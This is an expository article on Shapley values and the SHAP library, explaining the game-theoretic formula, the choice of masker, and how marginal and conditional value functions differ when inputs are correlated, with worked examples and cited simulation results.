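# Shapley values with correlated inputs: what SHAP's partition explainer assumes, and how to read its results for image models

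## What does a Shapley value say about a model's prediction?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods, and a Python library, for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Suppose an image classifier gives one photograph a "dog" score of 0.92, and its average score across other photographs is 0.10. SHAP divides the difference of 0.82 among the inputs, here the photograph's pixels or regions, and gives each a signed number. This number is the input's Shapley value, the average change in the model's output when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, and Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

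Applying the rule requires knowing what the model would output with some of its inputs missing. Much of the disagreement over SHAP stems from this requirement, and the dispute is strongest when the inputs are correlated, as the pixels of an image nearly always are.

### Splitting the proceeds of a game

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. A coalition is any subset $S$ of the players, and $v(S)$ is the amount its members earn together without the other players. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players who earn 7, 11 and 14 when each acts alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The problem is how to split the 25 among the three players.

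Shapley's rule adds the players one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in earnings, called the player's marginal contribution. This contribution depends on the order. Player 1 contributes 7 if added first but only 2 if added last, because the other two already earn 23 together. The rule therefore averages each player's contribution over all six possible orders. Player 1 gets 32/6, player 2 gets 50/6 and player 3 gets 68/6, which add up to 25.

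One can write the same average as a sum over coalitions instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is player $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, and the fraction is a share of orderings. For $i$ to arrive and find exactly the members of $S$ present, those members must have come first, in any of $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ players must come afterwards, again in any order. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the $n!$ orders in total gives the weight. For player 1 in the game above:

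| Already present | Earnings before | Earnings after | Contribution | Orders | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 of 6 | 1/3 |
| player 2 | 11 | 18 | 7 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
| player 3 | 14 | 21 | 7 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
| players 2 and 3 | 23 | 25 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 1/3 |

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) writes the weight as $1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\bigr)$. This form shows more clearly than the factorials that every coalition size has the same total weight, $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With 100 players, the empty coalition has as much weight as all the coalitions of 50 players combined.

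*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the Shapley value with two values that use other weightings. The leave-one-out value measures only the loss when a player quits the full group, and the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally. The players in the three-player game have 25 to divide, but the leave-one-out values are 2, 4 and 7, which total 13, and the Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which total 26.25.

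### The axioms

Shapley's case for his weights was that they follow from a few demands on any fair division. In the usual modern list there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy (or null player): a player who never changes any coalition's earnings gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one adds the earnings of two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of the player's shares in the two.

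Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own list as three axioms, with the dummy condition included in efficiency. Additivity is the least obvious as a matter of fairness, but it is useful in machine learning. When a model's output is the sum of many small decision trees, one can compute the Shapley values for each tree and add them.

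Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties, adapted from a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young. The distinctive property is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's credit must not fall.

### From players to inputs

To explain a prediction, we treat the model's inputs as the players and define $v(S)$ as the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are visible. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. The symptoms interact, since the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. For a patient with both, revealing the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and revealing the cough then lowers it to 2, so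 fever gets +5 and cough gets −3. In the reverse order, cough gets +5 and fever gets −3. Each symptom's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, $(5-3)/2 = 1$. The two values sum to 2, the patient's score minus the score with neither symptom.

A Shapley value is an average over situations and need not match what happens in any of them. The fever's value is 1, but a fever either raises this score by 5 or lowers it by 3. For this patient, curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, even though the fever's value is positive.

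Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people recruited online to divide the score in this case between the symptoms. Their answers agreed with SHAP much better than with two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. This is some evidence that the averaging matches people's sense of fair credit. But the study could not test cases where "without" has no agreed meaning, because everyone knows what a patient without a fever is.

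Most models cannot produce an output from only some of their inputs. A classifier that takes 50,000 pixel values cannot run on 30,000 of them. An older method, Shapley regression values, trains a separate linear model for every subset of inputs. This takes a lot of computation, and the resulting values describe the whole collection of models instead of the one in use. The common solution is a masker, a procedure that keeps the visible inputs and replaces the hidden ones. The replacement may be a fixed reference such as zero or the mean. More often, the masker uses background data, which is a sample of real inputs. It fills the hidden positions with the values from each background example in turn, and $v(S)$ is the average of the model's outputs on the resulting mixtures.

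With every input hidden, what remains is the model's average output over the background data. This is the base value. Textbook games start from $v(\emptyset)=0$, whereas a model usually outputs something even then, so in SHAP the efficiency axiom takes the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = f(x) - \text{base value},$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for the input $x$.

### What the axioms leave open

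Shapley values can depend as much on the masker as on the model. For the patient with fever and cough, whose score is 2, the calculation above replaced a hidden symptom with "not present". Suppose the masker instead uses background data of four patients, one for each combination of symptoms. The base value becomes $(0+5+5+2)/4 = 3$. With only the fever visible, the cough is present in half of the mixtures, so $v$ is $(5+2)/2 = 3.5$, and it is also 3.5 with only the cough visible. Each symptom's value is then $\tfrac12[(3.5-3)+(2-3.5)] = -0.5$, where before it was +1, although the model and the patient are the same. Both pairs are correct Shapley values. The +1 values explain why the patient scores higher than a healthy person, and the −0.5 values explain why the patient scores lower than the average of the four background patients.

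As Janzing and colleagues put it, asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after one has specified what the input should have been instead. The axioms don't specify this, because they all take $v$ as given. The uniqueness theorem that people cite in favour of Shapley values fixes the split once somebody has chosen $v$, but it gives no reason to prefer one $v$ to another. Users of SHAP often cite it as if it did. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) goes a little too far in calling the theorem "meaningless" on the grounds that there are many ways to turn a model into a game and they give very different results.

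With a fixed reference, an input's Shapley value can depend on how the input is coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model of height, weight and gender. In a linear model, an input's value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and the reference. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, and the reference is zero, gender gets no credit in any woman's prediction and its full coefficient in every man's. Swapping the codes and refitting the model reverses this pattern without changing the predictions. With the mean as the reference, the coding makes no difference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point.

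The axioms also constrain $v$, not the model behind it. Janzing and colleagues discuss a case from Sundararajan and Najmi in which the model adds two independent inputs, each equal to 1 or 2, and both inputs are 2 in the prediction being explained. Suppose the first input is 2 in 90% of the background data and the second in only 10%. The credits are then 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the inputs identically. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value raises the sum further above its average, and that symmetry holds in the game $v$, where the inputs contribute different amounts. Their reply seems right if the question is why this output differs from the average. It also means that two inputs' Shapley values may differ because of the background data alone.

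### SHAP as a method and as software

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing Shapley values to machine learning in 2010, and dates wide adoption from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper and its software. Part of Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per input. They also showed that, within this class, only Shapley values have the three properties they specified.

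They also proposed KernelSHAP, an estimator for any model that one can run. It replaces the average over orders with a regression. KernelSHAP picks a number of coalitions, runs the model on the masked input for each, and fits a linear function with one 0-or-1 variable per input, 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. A coalition $S$ enters the fit with weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

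This weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fitted function must equal the base value for the empty coalition and the prediction for the full one. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every coalition, and estimates if it includes only a sample. By default, according to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP makes 2,048 evaluations plus two per input unit and, since version 0.47.0, selects only the top ten inputs for the regression.

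KernelSHAP is now one of many explainers in SHAP's *API Reference*, which also lists explainers for tree ensembles, linear models and neural networks, and general-purpose ones that sample orderings of the inputs or enumerate every coalition. Another, the partition explainer, divides credit through a hierarchy of grouped inputs. According to SHAP's documentation, the library's main interface takes a model and a masker and chooses the algorithm by default. Two people who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have used different algorithms and different maskers.

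### Why nobody computes the values exactly for pixels

The exact formula requires $v$ for all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ inputs, so each additional input doubles the work. Fifteen inputs have 32,768 coalitions, and with 100 background examples in the masker, explaining one prediction takes more than three million model runs. According to SHAP's documentation, its exact explainer is practical for fewer than about 15 inputs that differ from the background.

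Images are far beyond that. Lundberg and Lee used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset for a demonstration. Each image measures only 28 by 28 pixels but has $2^{784}$ coalitions of pixels, a number with 237 digits. They ran KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and its number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits.

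Shapley values can be estimated by sampling random orders of the inputs and averaging each input's marginal contribution across them. The estimates converge as the number of orders grows, but a single order of 50,176 pixels takes about 50,176 model evaluations, and hiding one pixel hardly changes the output of most classifiers. The alternative is to have fewer players by hiding and showing pixels in blocks. Naudot and colleagues point out that this changes the game itself, so scores from two different groupings are not directly comparable.

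### Correlation and dependence

Two inputs are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities for the other. They are correlated, in the strict sense, if one tends to rise or fall linearly as the other rises. Independent inputs have zero correlation, but inputs with zero correlation can still be dependent. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square, even though the number determines the square. Writers on SHAP often say "correlated" when they mean "dependent", which is the property that matters for a masker.

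In medical records, height and weight are dependent because tall people tend to be heavier. Adjacent pixels in a photograph are much more strongly dependent. If one pixel shows a dog's brown fur, the pixel beside it is very probably a similar brown, though often not at the edge of the dog. Distant pixels are also dependent, but much more weakly. For example, sea at the bottom of a picture makes sky at the top more likely. A masker that fills a hidden pixel from another photograph, without regard to the visible pixels around it, treats the pixel and its neighbours as independent.

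## Where does standard SHAP treat inputs as independent, and what goes wrong when they are not?

Standard SHAP treats inputs as independent in one step, the calculation of $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the output one should expect from the model given the values of the visible inputs. Let $x_S$ be the visible part of the input $x$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be the hidden inputs, treated as random. The definition is

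$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \int f(x_S, z)\,p(z \mid x_S)\,dz .$$

For a patient whose visible height is 195 cm, the conditional value function averages the model's output over the weights of people who are that tall. Computing it requires the distribution $p(z \mid x_S)$, which is seldom known and must be estimated separately for every coalition.

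Lundberg and Lee therefore replace it with an approximation:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] = \int f(x_S, z)\,p(z)\,dz \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Here $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$ are rows of the background data. This is the marginal value function, also called interventional in SHAP's documentation. The only difference between the two formulas is that this one uses $p(z)$ instead of $p(z \mid x_S)$. Lundberg and Lee label this step "assume feature independence" and call the assumption optional. If we also make their optional assumption that the model is linear, we can replace the average with a single model run in which every hidden input is set to its mean.

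Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* that KernelSHAP assumes independence only when it replaces $v_{\text{cond}}$ with $v_{\text{marg}}$. Its regression over coalitions works for any $v$. Sampling more coalitions, or enumerating all of them, therefore brings the result closer to the Shapley values of $v_{\text{marg}}$ but doesn't reduce the gap between $v_{\text{marg}}$ and $v_{\text{cond}}$. For tabular data, SHAP's Independent masker averages over a background dataset, using at most 100 of its rows by default.

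*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes two modes of TreeSHAP, the library's fast algorithm for ensembles of decision trees. The interventional mode fills hidden inputs from a background sample, as above. The path-dependent mode follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a hidden input and weights each branch by the share of training data that went down it. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), KernelSHAP approximates the interventional values, whereas what TreeSHAP computes depends on how the user initialises the explainer.

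Papers disagree on whether to call independence an assumption of SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says KernelSHAP's default inherits this assumption, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) treats the marginal version as a simplification that assumes independence for the sake of implementation. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* rejects this description for both modes of TreeSHAP, arguing that the two modes answer different questions about the model and the data. The disagreement is mostly about what $v_{\text{marg}}$ is for. It is an average that is well defined for any data and requires no assumption, but using it to estimate $v_{\text{cond}}$, as Lundberg and Lee did, assumes independence.

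### What a background row preserves

As Janzing and colleagues note, the marginal value function removes only the dependence between hidden and visible inputs, and the hidden inputs stay dependent on one another. Suppose a model takes height, weight and age, and only the height, 195 cm, is visible. The masker takes the other two values from one background row, say 38 kg and 11 years. These two values fit together because they come from the same child, but neither fits a height of 195 cm.

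A cruder procedure draws each hidden input separately, so it might combine 38 kg with an age of 60. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* calls this the joint-marginal variant and warns that it produces even more unrealistic combinations. The analysts in its study still rated this variant the clearest.

For a single coalition, $v_{\text{marg}}$ equals $v_{\text{cond}}$ if the visible inputs as a group are independent of the hidden ones. But the Shapley value uses all coalitions, and in half of them, one of any two given inputs is visible and the other is hidden. For the formulas to agree in every coalition, whatever the model, all the inputs must be mutually independent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) states this stronger assumption.

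### A model with two identical inputs

A small example shows what can go wrong. A model has three inputs, each 0 or 1. In real data $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and $x_3$ is independent of both, so only four combinations occur: (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The model outputs 1 for (1,1,1) and 0 for the other three.

The model also has outputs for the four combinations that never occur. Let $f(1,0,1)=c$, $f(0,1,1)=d$, and $f(1,0,0)=f(0,1,0)=0$. Training data cannot determine $c$ and $d$, and no accuracy test on real data can reveal their values.

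Now explain the prediction for (1,1,1) with (0,0,0) as the reference, so that hiding an input sets it to 0. The value function is $v(\{1,3\})=c$, $v(\{2,3\})=d$, $v(\{1,2,3\})=1$, and 0 for every other coalition. For $x_1$, Shapley's formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13(1-d) + \tfrac16(0-0) + \tfrac16(c-0) + \tfrac13(0-0) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{c}{6} - \tfrac{d}{3}.$$

The same calculation for the other two inputs gives

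$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{d}{6} - \tfrac{c}{3}, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{c+d}{6}.$$

Each choice of $c$ and $d$ is a different model, but all these models agree on every real input:

| $c$ | $d$ | When the model outputs 1 | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all three inputs are 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
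| 1 | 1 | $x_3$ is 1, and so is $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | all three are 1 (but it outputs 4 for (1,0,1)) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, $x_2$ gets a value of −1, as if its presence had lowered the output. But in real data, $x_2$ is never present without $x_1$, and the output always stays in the range from 0 to 1. The −1 comes entirely from the model's output of 4 for a combination that never occurs. A larger $c$ would make the value of $x_2$ even lower.

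The Shapley values in each row add up to 1, the prediction minus the base value. This property, called efficiency, holds for any $v$, so checking the sum cannot reveal the problem. The problem can also affect an input that is independent of the others. The Shapley value of $x_3$ ranges from 1/3 to 1 in the table because the effect of $x_3$ in these models depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The impossible combinations have so much influence because every marginal contribution of $x_1$ includes one. Each of the four differences in the formula for $\phi_1$ compares a coalition that contains $x_1$ with the same coalition without it. The comparison changes $x_1$ but keeps $x_2$ the same, so their values must differ in one of the two inputs.

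A larger background sample reduces the effect but does not remove it. Suppose the background data consist of the four real inputs, equally often. With $c=d=0$, the three Shapley values are 5/24, 5/24 and 1/3. With $c=4$ and $d=0$, they are 7/8, −5/8 and 1/2. Both sets add up to 3/4, because the base value is now 1/4. When only $x_3$ is visible, the masker takes $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the same row, so they agree and the model receives a real input. The model can receive an input in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree only when a coalition shows one of them and hides the other. The conditional value function never runs the model on such inputs, so its Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 5/12 whatever $c$ and $d$ are.

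### Simulations with known conditional values

Correlation can also change Shapley values when the model behaves sensibly on impossible inputs. Let the model be $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The marginal value of $x_1$ is simply $x_1$. Under the conditional value function, seeing $x_1$ also changes the expected value of $x_2$ to $\rho x_1$, and the Shapley value becomes

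$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

For $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the marginal values are 2 and 1, and the conditional values are 2.4 and 0.6. The model is the same simple sum everywhere, so the difference comes from what the two calculations measure, not from strange model outputs.

*RelShap* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the model is $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$, $X_2$ is a function of $X_1$, and the inputs have means of 4.5 and 2.5. For an input with $X_1=k$ and $X_2=b$, KernelSHAP treats the inputs as independent and gives $X_1$ a credit of $\alpha(k-4.5)$ and $X_2$ a credit of $\beta(b-2.5)$. If $X_2$ is instead fixed whenever $X_1$ is known, half of the credit for $X_2$ moves to $X_1$. *RelShap* makes this correction in one direction only. When only $X_2$ is known, it still averages over all values of $X_1$, even though $X_2$ usually carries some information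 about $X_1$.

Aas and colleagues tested how far KernelSHAP's results are from the conditional values when the data are more complicated. They used simulated data because the true conditional values are unknown for real datasets. Their experiments with three inputs combined two kinds of model with three input distributions:

- The models were a linear regression, fitted to data from a sum of the three inputs, and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, fitted to a sum of three step functions.
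- The inputs were normally distributed with a correlation between 0 and 0.98, or skewed and heavy-tailed, or drawn from two separate clusters.

In each setting, they trained ten models on 2,000 examples each and explained 1,000 predictions in total. They included every coalition, so the results contain no error from sampling coalitions.

With the linear model and normal inputs, KernelSHAP was accurate at zero correlation. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, every method that estimated the conditional distributions was more accurate than KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP was also less accurate than these methods in the other five settings. TreeSHAP, which was supposed to account for some of the dependence, was slightly better than KernelSHAP with normal and skewed inputs but worse with clustered ones.

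Aas and colleagues then used ten inputs, one of which had no effect on the outcome. For the step-function model with skewed, heavy-tailed inputs, the mean absolute errors per Shapley value were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Conditional, assuming normal inputs | 0.377 |
| Conditional, weighting similar training examples | 0.307 |
| Conditional, combining the two | 0.199 |

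The best method's error was about a sixth of KernelSHAP's. Following paths through the trees gave TreeSHAP practically no benefit. With normally distributed inputs, TreeSHAP did slightly better than KernelSHAP when the dependence between inputs was weak or moderate, and worse when it was strong.

"Error" here means distance from the conditional values. In the linear experiments, the regression is close to the true rule even where there are no data, so nearly all of KernelSHAP's error is the difference between the two definitions, as in the two-input sum above. Someone who wanted the marginal values would not count this difference as error. But the experiments do show that $v_{\text{marg}}$ is a poor approximation of $v_{\text{cond}}$ even at modest correlations. This matters because Lundberg and Lee originally justified $v_{\text{marg}}$ as an approximation of $v_{\text{cond}}$.

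Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default from 28 inputs, computed from customers' account balances and transactions. Most pairs of inputs were nearly uncorrelated, but some inputs formed strongly correlated clusters. KernelSHAP and the combined conditional method gave similar values for two inputs that were almost independent of all the others, but very different values for two inputs with many strong dependencies. The results still differed when Aas and colleagues added up the values within 12 groups of correlated inputs. For one customer, the same group raised the default probability most under the conditional method and lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The true values are unknown here, so the example shows only that the choice of method can reverse an explanation.

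### Results with newer estimators

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls using $v_{\text{marg}}$ the independence method and describes it as a biased estimator of the conditional values when inputs are dependent. In 2026, Olsen and Christensen compared this method with current conditional estimators on standard public datasets. One of the newer estimators uses TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, to predict the model's output from the visible inputs alone. The others in the table below train a separate tree-based model for each coalition.

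The true values of $v(S)$ are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen scored the estimates by their mean squared distance from the full prediction $f(x)$ across coalitions and test examples (lower is better).

| Dataset | Inputs | Average correlation | Independence method | Conditional estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 (TabPFN) |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 (TabPFN) |
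| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forests) |
| Adult | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 (CatBoost) |

The gap is by far the largest for Abalone, where the inputs are strongly correlated measurements of shellfish. But it doesn't shrink steadily as the average correlation falls. The independence method's score is about twice the conditional one for Wine but only about 1.6 times for Diabetes, where the average correlation is higher. The average can be low even when a few pairs of inputs are strongly dependent, and the figure for Adult leaves out the non-numerical inputs. A low average correlation is therefore weak evidence that assuming independence is harmless.

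This scoring favors conditional methods. Among all functions of the visible inputs, the conditional expectation has the lowest mean squared distance from the full prediction, so no method can score better than a perfect conditional estimator. The size of the difference between scores is still informative. The visible inputs do not fully determine the prediction, which adds the same unavoidable amount to every method's score, and this amount cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For Abalone, the difference of about 7.5 is therefore, apart from sampling noise, a lower bound on the mean squared gap between the independence method's $v(S)$ and the true conditional expectation.

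### Extrapolation

The outputs $c$ and $d$ were free choices in the three-input example, but in a trained model they depend on how the training algorithm extrapolates to regions without data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines how this affects explanations. It tests permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. It does not test SHAP, but shuffling creates the same kind of mixture as a masker that hides a single input. For example, if a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

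In their main simulation, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations of ten inputs and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had equal weights. When all inputs were independent, a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression ranked the inputs in the same order. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% larger. The linear regression's ranking did not change.

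A simpler simulation showed why. The outcome depended only on $x_1$ and noise, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ were strongly correlated, so nearly all the data lay along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, the random forest learned that $x_2$ has little effect. Shuffling moved many points into the empty corners, where one input is large and the other small. There, each decision tree predicts the average outcome of training examples from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which input the tree happened to split on. The forest averages many such trees, so its output in the corners also varied with $x_2$, which made $x_2$ appear important.

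The neural networks erred differently, disagreeing with each other much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal when trained on different samples from the same distribution. Retraining the model may therefore change an explanation that relies on the corners, even if the predictions for real inputs barely change.

More data helped when the correlation was weak but did not remove the effect when it was strong. Hooker and Mentch also trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under permutation importance, but it ranked low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring the loss of accuracy. Retraining avoids forcing the model to extrapolate, but it measures whether other inputs can make up for the loss of temperature, which is different from what permutation importance measures.

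Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) extend the warning to SHAP in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*. They write that filling hidden inputs from their marginal distribution can make the values rely on the model's outputs where it has very little data. SHAP may be more exposed to this problem than permutation importance because it hides groups of inputs of every size instead of one input at a time. The amount of distortion in a particular explanation depends on the model, and Hooker and Mentch's rankings do not directly measure it for SHAP.

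In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) say that importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling are flawed because of extrapolation errors. They propose three alternatives that restrict which input values can be combined, and report that these reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use learning theory to ask whether an explanation reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. If a user knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values reduce this complexity no more than the prediction alone does. They reduce it further if the user also knows that the tree is shallow. The result is about flexible models in general and does not require correlated inputs. It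 is consistent with the three-input example, where the model could have any output at (1,0,1). A guarantee that the model is simple would limit $c$ and $d$, and therefore the Shapley values.

### When the assumption is harmless

If all inputs are mutually independent, $v_{\text{marg}}$ and $v_{\text{cond}}$ are equal for every coalition, and mixing values from different rows produces combinations that could have occurred. Designed experiments and simulations can meet this condition, but observational data seldom do.

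Extrapolation does not cause problems for an additive model, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, even if the inputs are correlated. The masker may still create impossible combinations, but each term receives only values of its own input that occur in real data. An input's marginal value is its own term minus the average of that term over the background data. Linear regression is an additive model, which is why extrapolation did not distort its results in Hooker and Mentch's test. The marginal values still differ from the conditional ones, as they did for the sum of two inputs.

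The assumption also does no harm if the reader wants to know how the model's formula depends on its inputs, including inputs that never occur. In the second row of the three-input table, the model uses $x_1$ and $x_3$ and ignores $x_2$, and the marginal values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The conditional value function would give $x_2$ some credit because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Even the values 1, −1 and 1 correctly summarize a model that outputs 4 when $x_2$ is missing. They mislead only readers who take them to describe how $x_2$ affects predictions for real inputs. For this reason, Janzing and colleagues regard the marginal version as the right definition rather than an approximation.

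Image classifiers meet neither of the first two conditions, because the pixels in an image are dependent and each pixel's effect on the output depends on the pixels around it. When a masker fills in single pixels without regard to the visible ones, the resulting Shapley values describe the classifier's behaviour on images that include many patchworks unlike any photograph.

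## Should hidden inputs be filled in conditionally on the visible ones?

The direct fix is to fill hidden inputs with values that fit the visible ones. The masker draws these values from $p(z \mid x_S)$, as the definition of $v_{\text{cond}}$ requires, so the model receives only inputs that could occur in real data.

In the three-input example, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and the background data contain the four real inputs equally often. For the prediction at (1,1,1), each conditional $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the real inputs that match the visible values:

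| Visible inputs | Real inputs that match | $v_{\text{cond}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 1/4 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ or both | (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ with $x_1$, $x_2$ or both | (1,1,1) | 1 |

With these numbers, Shapley's formula gives 1/6 for each of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 5/12 for $x_3$. The calculation does not use the free outputs $c$ and $d$, so every model in the example has the same conditional values.

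Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that if two models agree on all real data, their conditional Shapley values are the same, but their marginal values can differ. They call the conditional version "on-manifold" and the marginal one "off-manifold", where the data manifold is the region in which real inputs lie.

### Credit for inputs that the model ignores

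The conditional version can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues show this with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the two inputs are fair coins that always land the same way. For the prediction at (1,1), the two value functions are:

| Visible inputs | $v_{\text{marg}}$ | $v_{\text{cond}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
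| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional maskers differ only when $x_2$ is visible and $x_1$ is hidden. The marginal masker then replaces $x_1$ with 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the conditional masker sets $x_1=1$ because $x_2=1$ implies it. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Under the conditional value function, whichever input comes first raises $v$ by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4.

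This result doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to $v$, and $x_2$ does change $v_{\text{cond}}$. Janzing and colleagues accept that the conditional version satisfies Shapley's axioms. They object that users want to know whether $f$ depends on an input, and a non-zero conditional value does not tell them. They argue for the marginal version on the grounds that explaining a computation means asking how its output changes when somebody sets some of its inputs by hand. Setting these inputs leaves the others at their usual joint distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives exactly $v_{\text{marg}}$. They conclude that better approximations of $v_{\text{cond}}$, such as those of Aas and colleagues, "improve" SHAP in the wrong direction.

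Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure kept only three of the ten inputs (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the other seven still received non-zero conditional credit. They warn that this could lead someone doing a fairness audit to believe that a model uses an input when it does not.

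Sundararajan and Najmi's second objection concerns sparse data. They estimated $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ by averaging over the training examples that match the explained patient exactly on the visible inputs. If each of the patient's values is unique in the data, revealing any single input leaves only the patient's own row. The first input revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives all ten inputs the same value. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. They also tried counting near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. This made the values less sensitive to noise but dependent on the tolerance, and they saw no clear right way to choose it. The objection is serious in practice, but it applies to an estimator of the conditional values, while even a perfect estimator would still give credit to inputs the model ignores.

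### Models that behave alike on real data

One reply to the first objection is that it is unclear what it means for a model to ignore an input. In the coin example, $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ produce the same output for every real input, but the marginal values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1/2 and 0 for the first formula and 0 and 1/2 for the second. Frye and colleagues argue that a model's algebraic form can mislead in this way, and that conditional values instead measure how the model depends on the information in each input.

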